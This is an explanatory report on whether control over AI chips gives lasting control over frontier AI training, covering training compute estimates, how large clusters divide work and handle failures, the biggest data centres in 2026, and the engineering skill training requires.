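# Frontier AI training as a point of control: the hardware, skill and data it needs, and how long the dependence will last

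## What a frontier training run is, and what would make hardware a point of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at the time of its release. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models with software that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. Training takes so much arithmetic that it requires thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. Only a handful of companies can make those chips, and governments have begun to use this to limit who can buy them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed using the same hardware to monitor or hold back AI development worldwide.

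How far such measures can reach depends on what the chips do in a training run, and on whether anything else could do it.

### Inputs and stages

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to AI. Data is the material from which the model learns, usually trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Algorithms set the structure of the model and the procedure for adjusting it. Computing power, or "compute", carries out that procedure. People prepare the data, devise the algorithms and keep the machines running. AI also needs electricity. According to the paper, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, OpenAI's whole fleet had reached about 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025 and was equivalent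 to about 1.7 million H100s (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Two smaller Chinese developers spent more than twice as much on compute for research and development as on staff, according to Epoch AI's analysis of their listing documents. MiniMax spent $142 million on compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Companies list risks liberally in a prospectus, but Anthropic has also committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure. This spending shows that developers consider chips worth buying, but not how well they would do with fewer.

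Developers do most of the work of making a model in two stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of data, typically by repeatedly predicting the next token. At every step the chips calculate how the parameters should change and exchange the results, so the whole cluster has to work in sync. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

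These activities place different demands on a chip. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) explains that training depends on raw arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster, whereas inference is often limited by how fast memory can feed the processor. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating attempts, which separate copies of the model can do independently, so much of post-training resembles inference. A developer therefore needs the best hardware most for pre-training, and can still do a good deal of post-training and serve its users with second-rate chips or with chips in several separate clusters.

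### The size of a run

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A simple rule gives the approximate total:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Only active parameters count, because many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

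Take a model with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the figures for LongCat-2.0, a Chinese model from the company Meituan:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has 1.6 trillion parameters. If all of them had been active for every token, the estimated compute would have been about 33 times larger. The rule leaves out several smaller sources of computation, including the attention mechanism (which relates tokens to one another) and the routing of tokens to experts, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham treat the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

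The chip time a training run needs depends on its total operations, the chip's rated speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed that goes into the model's own calculations. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 30% utilisation it completes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, so the example run takes about 390,000 chip-days. That is more than a thousand years on one chip, or 39 days on 10,000. At 15% utilisation the run needs about 790,000 chip-days, and at 35% about 340,000. Failures and restarts add to these figures.

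Renting chips for 390,000 chip-days costs between $14 million and $28 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for Chinese developers. Many companies could pay that. But the sum covers only one successful run, not the long exploration that precedes it, which includes small trial models, tests of data mixtures, synthetic data generation, failed attempts and models that are never released.

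Denain and Wu give the best current estimate of the split. They compared each developer's spending on research compute with the cost of its final runs, which they derived with the same kind of calculation as above. Final runs, including post-training, made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024 (roughly $500 million out of $5 billion), 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess. Final runs also probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments keep chips less busy. Still, three developers of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their research compute on something other than the released model.

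Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, or serving users. If final training runs took the same share of research and training compute as in 2024, they used about a twentieth of the company's total.

A developer that has to find out for itself which ideas work needs many times the chips that its final run uses, so a restriction can hurt it even if it leaves enough chips for one big run. A follower that learns which ideas work from publications, rumours or a rival's outputs can skip much of the exploration, so the same restriction may hurt it less. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three cases.

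### Why compute looks easier to govern than the other inputs

The fullest argument for treating hardware as a point of control comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. They argue that compute matters a great deal for frontier models and that four properties make it governable.

A large training cluster is detectable because it fills a building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes, and needs permits and grid connections. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a building does not show which model is training inside it.

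Hardware is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same processing time. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because they can be copied for almost nothing, and the original owner cannot take the copies back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

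Hardware can be quantified, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

The supply chain for this hardware is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the institutes involved, compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade in its summary, *A major new 19-author report argues that governing computing power*. Each of the dual-use products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the chip supply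 chain have one to three companies. Data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so rules for them need not affect phones or games consoles.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out, as follows. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
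| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The table supports the comparative claim that compute is the easiest input for a government to control. It does not show that controlling compute is enough. If good algorithms or a copied model can substitute for chips, controlling the chips achieves little. Sastry and colleagues themselves list algorithmic progress, better hardware, evasion and the growth of separate supply chains among the things that could weaken the approach.

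### The claim as four conditions

The claim that control over hardware gives lasting control over frontier AI holds only if four things are true together:

1. Frontier training needs large quantities of advanced AI chips.
2. Nothing else can take their place.
3. Few parties control their supply.
4. All of this stays true for years.

The evidence that frontier training needs many chips goes back more than a decade. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by spending more, and performance rose fairly predictably as they did. A leading model trained on a small cluster, or several generations of improvement without growth in training compute, would be evidence against the need for chips. The one break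 in the pattern so far is GPT-5. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation until then, and expected the growth to resume.

Substitution is harder to judge, because algorithms improve for everyone. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original compute, but by then the leaders would have applied the same improvements to more chips. Matching last year's model with less compute is therefore weak evidence against the need for hardware. The evidence would be strong if a developer short of chips repeatedly reached new capabilities at the same time as the leaders, or before them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes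 ways this might happen, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and using more compute at inference to get better answers from a smaller model.

Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of chips slows the search for better algorithms. Epoch AI argues that it does, since testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If that is right, a country with a moderate shortage of chips will keep finding better algorithms to substitute for them.

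Chip supply looks concentrated at the manufacturing stage and less so further along the chain. Forlini reports that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia and AMD processors and on chips designed by Amazon and Google. No single designer can therefore shut it out, but this variety does not weaken TSMC's position. A second supply chain that could make good chips in quantity without TSMC and ASML would count against hardware being a point of control. So would smuggling or remote rental on a large scale, because a seller who cannot tell where chips end up does not control them. Egan says that smuggling has already eroded the American lead, and that China has put close to $100 billion into its own chip industry through a state fund.

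A chokepoint is durable if it still holds after others have spent years trying to replace, avoid or do without the controlled input. Durability therefore has to be judged from trends rather than from the situation at one moment. The evidence against it would be domestic output steadily rising faster than demand, each new model needing fewer restricted chips, or followers trailing by less and less time. Any of the conditions may also fail only in part, and a control that no longer prevents a rival from training a frontier model may still make the attempt slower and more expensive.

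### Three kinds of control

People who speak of "controlling compute" may have any of three aims in mind, and the conditions bear on each differently.

One aim is to deny chips to a rival state. Egan argues for this because chips are physical and come through a narrow, specialised supply chain, while know-how spreads. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Denial can succeed even if some chips leak through, provided the rival ends up with far fewer than it would have had. It depends heavily on all four conditions, and on the cooperation of every country that hosts a critical supplier.

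Another is to see who is training what. This depends more on records than on scarcity: registers of chips, reports from cloud companies about their largest customers, and notices from developers before big runs. It could work with many suppliers, so long as they all reported. But it works only if large runs still require large, visible clusters, and it needs information about how chips are used as well as who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so counting chips alone reveals little about frontier training.

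The most demanding aim is to limit everyone's training, including that of one's own companies and allies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would stop dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute, with chip tracking and independent compliance checks. Sastry and colleagues discuss devices that might do this, such as chips that cannot be linked beyond a set number, or that start a large job only after several parties approve it. They call such enforcement highly speculative. A general limit also tolerates much less leakage than denial does, because a single well-equipped holdout can defeat it, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that holdout would need.

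The aims can conflict. A state cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own, and a register or limit that relies on current manufacturers for enforcement does not cover chips from a separate supply chain.

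## How tens of thousands of chips are made to work as one machine

No single chip can hold a frontier model, let alone train one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper from Nvidia, adds up the memory needed to train a model with 405 billion parameters. The parameters take about 810 gigabytes. The gradients, which record how each parameter should change, take another 1,620, and the running averages that guide the updates take 4,860. Intermediate results add roughly 5,600. The total is nearly 12,900 gigabytes, while an H100 chip has 80. Training therefore needs more than 160 chips for memory alone, and finishing in weeks rather than years takes thousands more.

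### One training step

A test at Meta shows what the chips do together. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, ran a model with several trillion parameters on about 98,000 H100s. They split the chips into 12 groups of 8,192, and each group held a complete copy of the model. A step took about 20 seconds on average and went like this:

1. Each group takes its own share of the batch, the data from which the model learns in that step.
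2. The chips in the group run the data forward through the model and compare its predictions with the real data.
3. They work backwards through the model to find the gradients.
4. Chips that hold the same part of the model in different groups exchange their gradients and add them up.
5. Every chip uses the sum to update its part of the parameters, which makes the 12 copies identical again.

The chips add up the gradients in a ring. Each chip cuts its gradients into 12 portions and passes them, one at a time, to its neighbour, which adds its own figures and passes the result on. After 11 rounds each chip holds the complete sum for one portion, and after another 11 every chip holds all of them. Each chip sends a little less than twice the size of its own gradients however many copies join the ring, though with more copies the messages have to make more hops. Much of the exchange takes place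 while the chips are still working on step 3.

No chip can start the next step until it has the sum, so the slowest chip or link sets the pace for all the others. If each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running slowly in any given step, a cluster of 100,000 will have at least one slow chip in 63% of its steps. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, one slow chip could hold back thousands of others, and it often looked like a network fault, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because chips lowered their clock speed in the midday heat. When all the chips paused together, the site's power draw could change by tens of megawatts in an instant.

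### Five ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and its own data, and the groups exchange gradients once per step. In a common variant, the chips also divide the stored parameters among themselves and fetch each layer's parameters shortly before using them. This adds traffic, but the chips can fetch parameters while they compute, because the order in which they are needed is known in advance. Data parallelism therefore works well over slow links.

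Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside a single layer. Each chip multiplies its slice of a large matrix, and the chips then combine their partial results before the next calculation can begin. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the chips often sit idle during this exchange, so developers keep it on the fastest links.

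In pipeline parallelism one set of chips holds the early layers and another set holds the later ones. Only the results at the boundary have to travel, once in each direction for every slice of the batch. The price is idle time. At the start of a step the later stages wait for the first results to reach them. At the end they finish first, because the backward calculation runs from the last stage to the first, and they wait again while the early stages complete it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle to useful time as:

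(stages − 1) ÷ (blocks of layers per chip × slices)

With 8 stages, 32 slices and one block of layers per chip, the ratio is 7/32, or 22%. Giving each chip four smaller blocks from different depths of the model cuts the ratio to 5.5%, but the chips then exchange four times as many messages.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, which contain separate sub-networks called experts. Each chip holds a few of them. At every expert layer, a small router picks the experts for each token, and the chips send the token's data to those experts and collect the results. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and each chip's load depends on the text. If many tokens need the same expert, the chip that holds it delays the rest.

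Context parallelism splits a long text into segments and gives one to each chip. Attention works across the whole text, so the chips have to exchange data at every attention layer.

Developers use several of these forms of parallelism at once. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule. For a final phase on texts of up to a million tokens, Nvidia used 32-way context, 8-way tensor, 2-way pipeline and 128-way expert parallelism.

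Each step in that phase covered 25,165,824 tokens, or 24 texts of 1,048,576 tokens each. Context parallelism cut each text into 32 stretches of 32,768 tokens, and eight chips shared the calculation for each stretch. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's 108 layers into two stages, so one copy of the model occupied 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 chips. Expert parallelism needed no extra chips, because the same chips regrouped at each expert layer. Each of these layers had 512 experts divided among groups of 128 chips, so each chip held four experts per layer.

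Batch size also limits how many chips can be used. With 24 texts in a step, at most 24 copies can work at once, so this layout could use no more than 12,288 chips. A bigger batch would allow more, but developers cannot enlarge batches freely because batch size affects how well the model learns.

The router in Nvidia's model sends every token to 22 experts. The model first compresses each token's data from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 to ease the load on the network, but that still leaves about 45,000 numbers to send for each token at each expert layer, and as many to collect. Nvidia also tried to save bandwidth during the main pre-training by lowering the precision at which the chips accumulated some gradients, so that they could send fewer bits between copies of the model. At around 8 trillion tokens the model's errors began to rise, and Nvidia had to return to an earlier saved version and restore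 the full precision.

### Fast links inside a rack, slower ones outside

These patterns of traffic matter because links differ so much in speed. In an ordinary server, eight Nvidia chips share fast connections called NVLink. Nvidia's engineers put the bandwidth between servers at a fifth to a tenth of that. Nvidia's NVL72 uses NVLink to join 72 chips in one rack, so that each can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, counting both directions. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to join 384 of the company's Ascend chips across 16 racks. Each Ascend chip is slower than a current Nvidia chip. Putting more of them in one fast group makes up for part of the difference, but it uses more electricity and adds more parts that can fail.

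Messages between systems also take longer the farther they travel. Si and colleagues report that on Meta's network, a message to another rack takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone of the same building 15 times as long, and a message to another building 30 times as long. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips usually needs several buildings. The links between zones and buildings also have less capacity. The chips could together send 2.8 times as much data as these links can carry, down from 7 times for Llama 3.

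Engineers therefore run each form of parallelism over links that are fast enough for it. They keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack and run context and pipeline parallelism across longer distances. Meta kept each copy of its model within one building and sent only gradients between buildings.

Expert parallelism is especially hard to run efficiently, as an Nvidia benchmark with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows. Nvidia spread the model's 256 experts over groups of 64 chips. With H100s, each group covered eight servers, and exchanging tokens with standard software would have taken nearly half the time of each training step. With GB200s, each group fitted inside a single NVL72 rack. The GB200s reached 1,048 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with 368 trillion for the H100s.

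Most of that gap comes from the chips, not the links. The GB200 system achieved about 42% of its rated 16-bit speed, and the H100 system about 37%. The H100s came this close because engineers had rewritten the exchange and made it run at the same time as other calculations, which took spare memory and a lot of tuning. Good software can make up for much of the disadvantage of slower links. However, the benchmark overstates the performance of both systems, because Nvidia forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, which does not happen with real text.

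### How much of the rated speed reaches the model

Large clusters can be about as efficient as small ones while everything works. When Meta trained Llama 3, it measured 43% of the chips' rated speed on 8,000 chips and 41% on 16,000. In the test on 98,000 chips, each H100 performed about 450 trillion operations per second, or roughly 45% of its rated speed if the calculations ran at 16-bit precision. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of small Romanian models whose developers had only four H100s. They used 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP over 5,682 chip-hours, which also works out at about 45%.

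Recent mixture-of-experts runs have lower utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia B300s when it was running steadily, but the slow warm-up after each restart pulled the average down to 18%. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives about 18% for runs of a small mixture-of-experts model on 1,536 chips. Such models need little calculation for each token, but the chips still have to store every expert and move tokens between them. Matrix multiplication, which these chips do best, took about 70% of the running time in Nvidia's measurements of Llama 3 405B and less than half in DeepSeek-V3. Even so, a model that activates a tenth of its parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, so at half the utilisation it still trains five times as fast.

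Small differences between published figures mean little. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes jobs for which the training software reported 24.5% while hardware counters showed 15.6%, because the software had overestimated the arithmetic in an unusual model. The figures in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) are the highest rates observed for each set-up, and one comes from the best step of a nine-step run. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, but many developers still divide by the 16-bit speed, so the result can exceed 100%, as *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out. Large differences do matter, because a developer at 20% needs twice as many chips as one at 40% to finish on the same date.

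### Failures

All these figures describe a cluster while it is running. With this many parts, it often stops.

Suppose a chip, together with its share of the server and network, fails on average once every five years, or about 43,800 hours. A cluster of 16,000 chips would then have a failure about every 2.7 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every 26 minutes. In ordinary training, any of these failures stops the whole job, and the software has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume.

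Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Let S be the time it takes to save, T the interval between saves and M the average time between failures. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so:

Share of time lost ≈ S/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest when T = √(2SM), which engineers know as the square-root rule. The share lost is then about √(2S/M).

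| Cluster | Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 chips | 2.7 hours | 1 minute | 18 minutes | 11% |
| 16,000 chips | 2.7 hours | 5 seconds | 5 minutes | 3% |
| 100,000 chips | 26 minutes | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 28% |
| 100,000 chips | 26 minutes | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 8% |

The rule leaves out restart time. If each restart takes ten minutes, the smaller cluster loses another 6% of its time and the larger one loses another 38%. At 100,000 chips, slow restarts waste more time than slow saving.

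Meta's log for Llama 3 fits the five-year assumption well. In 54 days the company counted 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,000 chips, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip about every 5.7 years. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so saving must have taken well under a minute, because one-minute saves alone would have reduced useful time by about 10%. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automatic systems handled the rest.

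Newer figures from Meta fall on either side of one failure per chip every five years. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is one per chip every nine or ten years, and the job spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. But for 100,000 chips they report a failure every 18 minutes, or one per chip every 3.4 years. At the smaller job's rate, failures would come every 50 minutes. They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, so the figure is best treated as rough.

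Restarting also gets slower as clusters grow. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The useful share is even lower, because the cluster also has to repeat the work it did after the last checkpoint.

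Meta's answer was to let the other groups carry on when one fails. The failed group restarts by itself and copies the current state of the model from a healthy one. In the test on 98,000 chips, losing and recovering one of the 12 groups stopped the whole cluster for about three minutes in total. If a full repair takes ten minutes, the other 11 groups work through the remaining seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

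The method nearly doubles the useful time from the same chips. It also means Meta needs to write a full checkpoint to permanent storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Ordinary training could hardly progress on that schedule, because a failure would usually occur before the next save. However, the 80% figure is calculated from one short test. Meta found no lasting harm to model quality, but it tested this with only 256 chips and much smaller models.

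Much smaller clusters have trouble too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how South Korean companies trained the model Solar Open on 504 Nvidia B200s in 2025. A storage bottleneck appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and tests on two to four servers had not revealed it. Automatic recovery restarted the job in only four of 12 series of attempts, but that was still 2.7 times the success rate of manual recovery.

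### The largest sites in late 2026

The biggest AI sites now hold several times as many chips as Meta used in its test. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power the computing hardware at each site can draw, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

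| Site | Owner | Users | Computing power supply, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin with a planned capacity of about 2,260 megawatts by 2028. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

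Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, is the best-documented cluster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts its computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and its cost at $35.8 billion. The company's stock market filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s, or roughly 440,000 physical chips. The cost, including buildings, power and cooling, comes to about $81,000 per chip, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent.

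Builders began clearing the land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The first 110,000 chips were running by October, less than eight months later, and the site reached its present size in June 2026. For comparison, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days just to get from a finished roof to a working data centre. To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. It added batteries and cools the site with air-cooled chillers and large arrays of fans. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to draw 1,531 megawatts by early 2027 and to have cost $58 billion by then.

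These totals do not measure the size of a training run. Epoch AI counts buildings within roughly ten kilometres as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and the owner may divide the chips among several jobs or customers. Colossus 2 has at least three users. A site with the equivalent of a million H100s could host a run of that size only if its network, software and power supply let all the chips work on one job.

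### What a developer can buy, and what it has to build

Much of a cluster comes ready-made. Nvidia sells the NVL72 as a complete rack with its internal network, and supplies a standard library for communication between chips. Its Megatron Core software, which handles all five forms of parallelism, is free. A developer with a few hundred or a few thousand chips can do a lot with these.

Meta found standard parts inadequate at the largest scale. Si and colleagues report that Meta wrote its own communication library for Llama 4, which made training start up to 11 times faster on 96,000 chips and shortened each training step by up to 12%. Meta also designed the network between its buildings and wrote the tools that locate a faulty server among thousands. It has published the library's code, which saves others part of that work, but they still need people who can adapt it to a different network.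 Power and cooling also depend on the site.

Collecting chips is therefore only part of building a cluster. Someone who acquires 10,000 chips a few servers at a time and houses them in different places can still use them for inference and much of post-training, but not for pre-training with standard methods, because the chips lack the links that steps 2 to 4 depend on. Putting them in one building helps only if the owner also gets the switches, cables, power and software to join them. By Meta's figures, even in an excellent network, 100,000 chips can do the work of 80,000 or of 44,000, depending on how the cluster handles failures.

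A developer can also avoid most of this by renting. None of the three largest sites serves only its owner, and Amazon and Oracle built theirs for other companies' models. Anthropic now also uses Colossus 1, which Musk's company built. Renting 10,000 H100s for the 10²⁵-FLOP run worked out earlier would cost $14–28 million, while building the same capacity at Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent would take about $320 million. The owner would keep the cluster afterwards, so renting saves less for a company that trains all year round. But it gives a newcomer a working machine and the provider's staff to keep it running.

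A company can rent chips to train a large model without importing any, so a rule that applies only to chip sales does not cover it. But the owner of a cluster this large knows who is paying for it and can cut off their access at once, which a chip seller cannot do.

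## The engineering skill a large training run needs, and how scarce it is

Even a developer that rents a cluster needs its own engineers to train the model. They spend much of their time keeping the chips busy and looking for mistakes that produce no error message. If very few people could do this, a country with plenty of chips might still be unable to train a frontier model. Good engineers might also allow a country to train one with fewer chips.

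### What training engineers do

One task is to write kernels, the small programs a chip runs to carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. Starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, and mixture-of-experts models need many small ones, so the chips can spend a lot of time waiting. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes several remedies. Engineers can merge kernels, group the experts' small multiplications into larger ones, or record a sequence of kernels that the chip then replays without further instructions. These remedies can interfere with each other. A recorded sequence works only if the data keeps the same size, but the number of tokens each expert receives changes from step to step, so Nvidia had to write special kernels.

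Engineers also choose how to combine the five forms of parallelism. Nvidia's advice is to find the layouts that fit in memory, pick the fastest, and then measure where the time goes and fix the worst delays. Small changes can matter a lot. In expert parallelism, the amount of data each chip sends at an expert layer is about:

tokens × experts per token × numbers per token × (group size − 1) ÷ group size

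Going from groups of 8 chips to groups of 64 raises the amount of data each chip sends by only 12.5%. But if each server holds eight chips, almost nine-tenths of that data has to leave the server with groups of 64, whereas none does with groups of 8.

Low-precision arithmetic also causes trouble. Rounding errors can build up over millions of operations, so engineers have to work out which parts of the calculation tolerate them. Nvidia misjudged this in its Nemotron 3 Ultra run and had to go back to an earlier version. Repeating a trillion tokens in a run of this size takes 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule, or about 13,000 H100 chip-days at 30% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $600,000.

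Sometimes the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real data, suddenly jumps. Google's engineers saw about 20 of these spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. *COPUS* (2026) reports that they restarted each time from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had set it off. The developers of OPT, another model, reduced the size of the updates before restarting.

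Rolling back a run wastes work, and many spikes pass on their own, so someone has to decide whether to wait. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team let the run continue through a narrow spike but rolled it back after a cluster of wide ones. They abandoned some stretches of training that had diverged too badly. Most of the spikes came in the first 40% of training.

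Removing bad data is not a good fix for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error during training. In small test runs, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) traced most of the height of these spikes to a handful of tokens with extremely large errors. Skipping those tokens removed the spikes, but the model then learned less well overall. The paper also found no pattern in the tokens that engineers could use to filter the data beforehand.

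A spike can also come from a faulty chip that miscalculates without reporting an error. Google's Gemini team estimated that such faults could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). The errors that cause the biggest spikes are not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade as training goes on while others distort later updates and do lasting damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step when one appears. This worked in the paper's experiments, but the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

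Software faults can be just as hard to notice. The loss may fall normally while the program trains on wrongly formatted text or saves the wrong parameters. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find such faults before a long run. It tests each part of the process separately against an answer produced independently of the software being tested. For example, it fills every parameter with an invalid value before loading a saved model, so any parameter the loader skips is easy to spot.

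Failures are expensive when they are discovered late. Wen and colleagues cite a study of a Microsoft platform in which jobs that failed during model evaluation made up 24% of a sample of failed jobs but used 81% of the sample's chip time. On another company's platform, engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose the failures that reached them. Leaving 16,000 chips idle for that long would waste about $1.1 million at $2 per chip-hour.

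Finally, engineers have to predict a large run from small ones, because a developer cannot afford to try several versions of its biggest model. They train small models, see how the results change with size, and extend the trend. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the team behind K2-V2, tested this by training four models on the same 22 trillion tokens and scaling the settings together according to a rule. Once rescaled, the four loss curves were nearly identical, although the largest dense model had 8.5 times as many parameters as the smallest. A team with such a curve can tell early that a large run is going wrong. Small tests can still mislead, so the team chose its mixture of training data by the scores it predicted at full size rather than the small models' own scores.

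### What engineers publish and what they learn on the job

A newcomer can study much of this from public material. Nvidia gives away its Megatron Core training software. For K2-Horizon, the Abu Dhabi team released its training software, 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of data. The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and its pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule. That is about a fifth of the LongCat-2.0 estimate, but the run was still large, and nearly every step of it is public.

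Such reports save other teams from repeating mistakes and experiments. When the K2 team applied its reinforcement learning recipe for mathematics to its smallest model, the model's attempts lost their variety, which left it little to learn from. Alternating mathematics with coding solved the problem. The team also found that a small model learned coding better if it had already trained on mathematics.

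Methods also spread without code. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small group of academics came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

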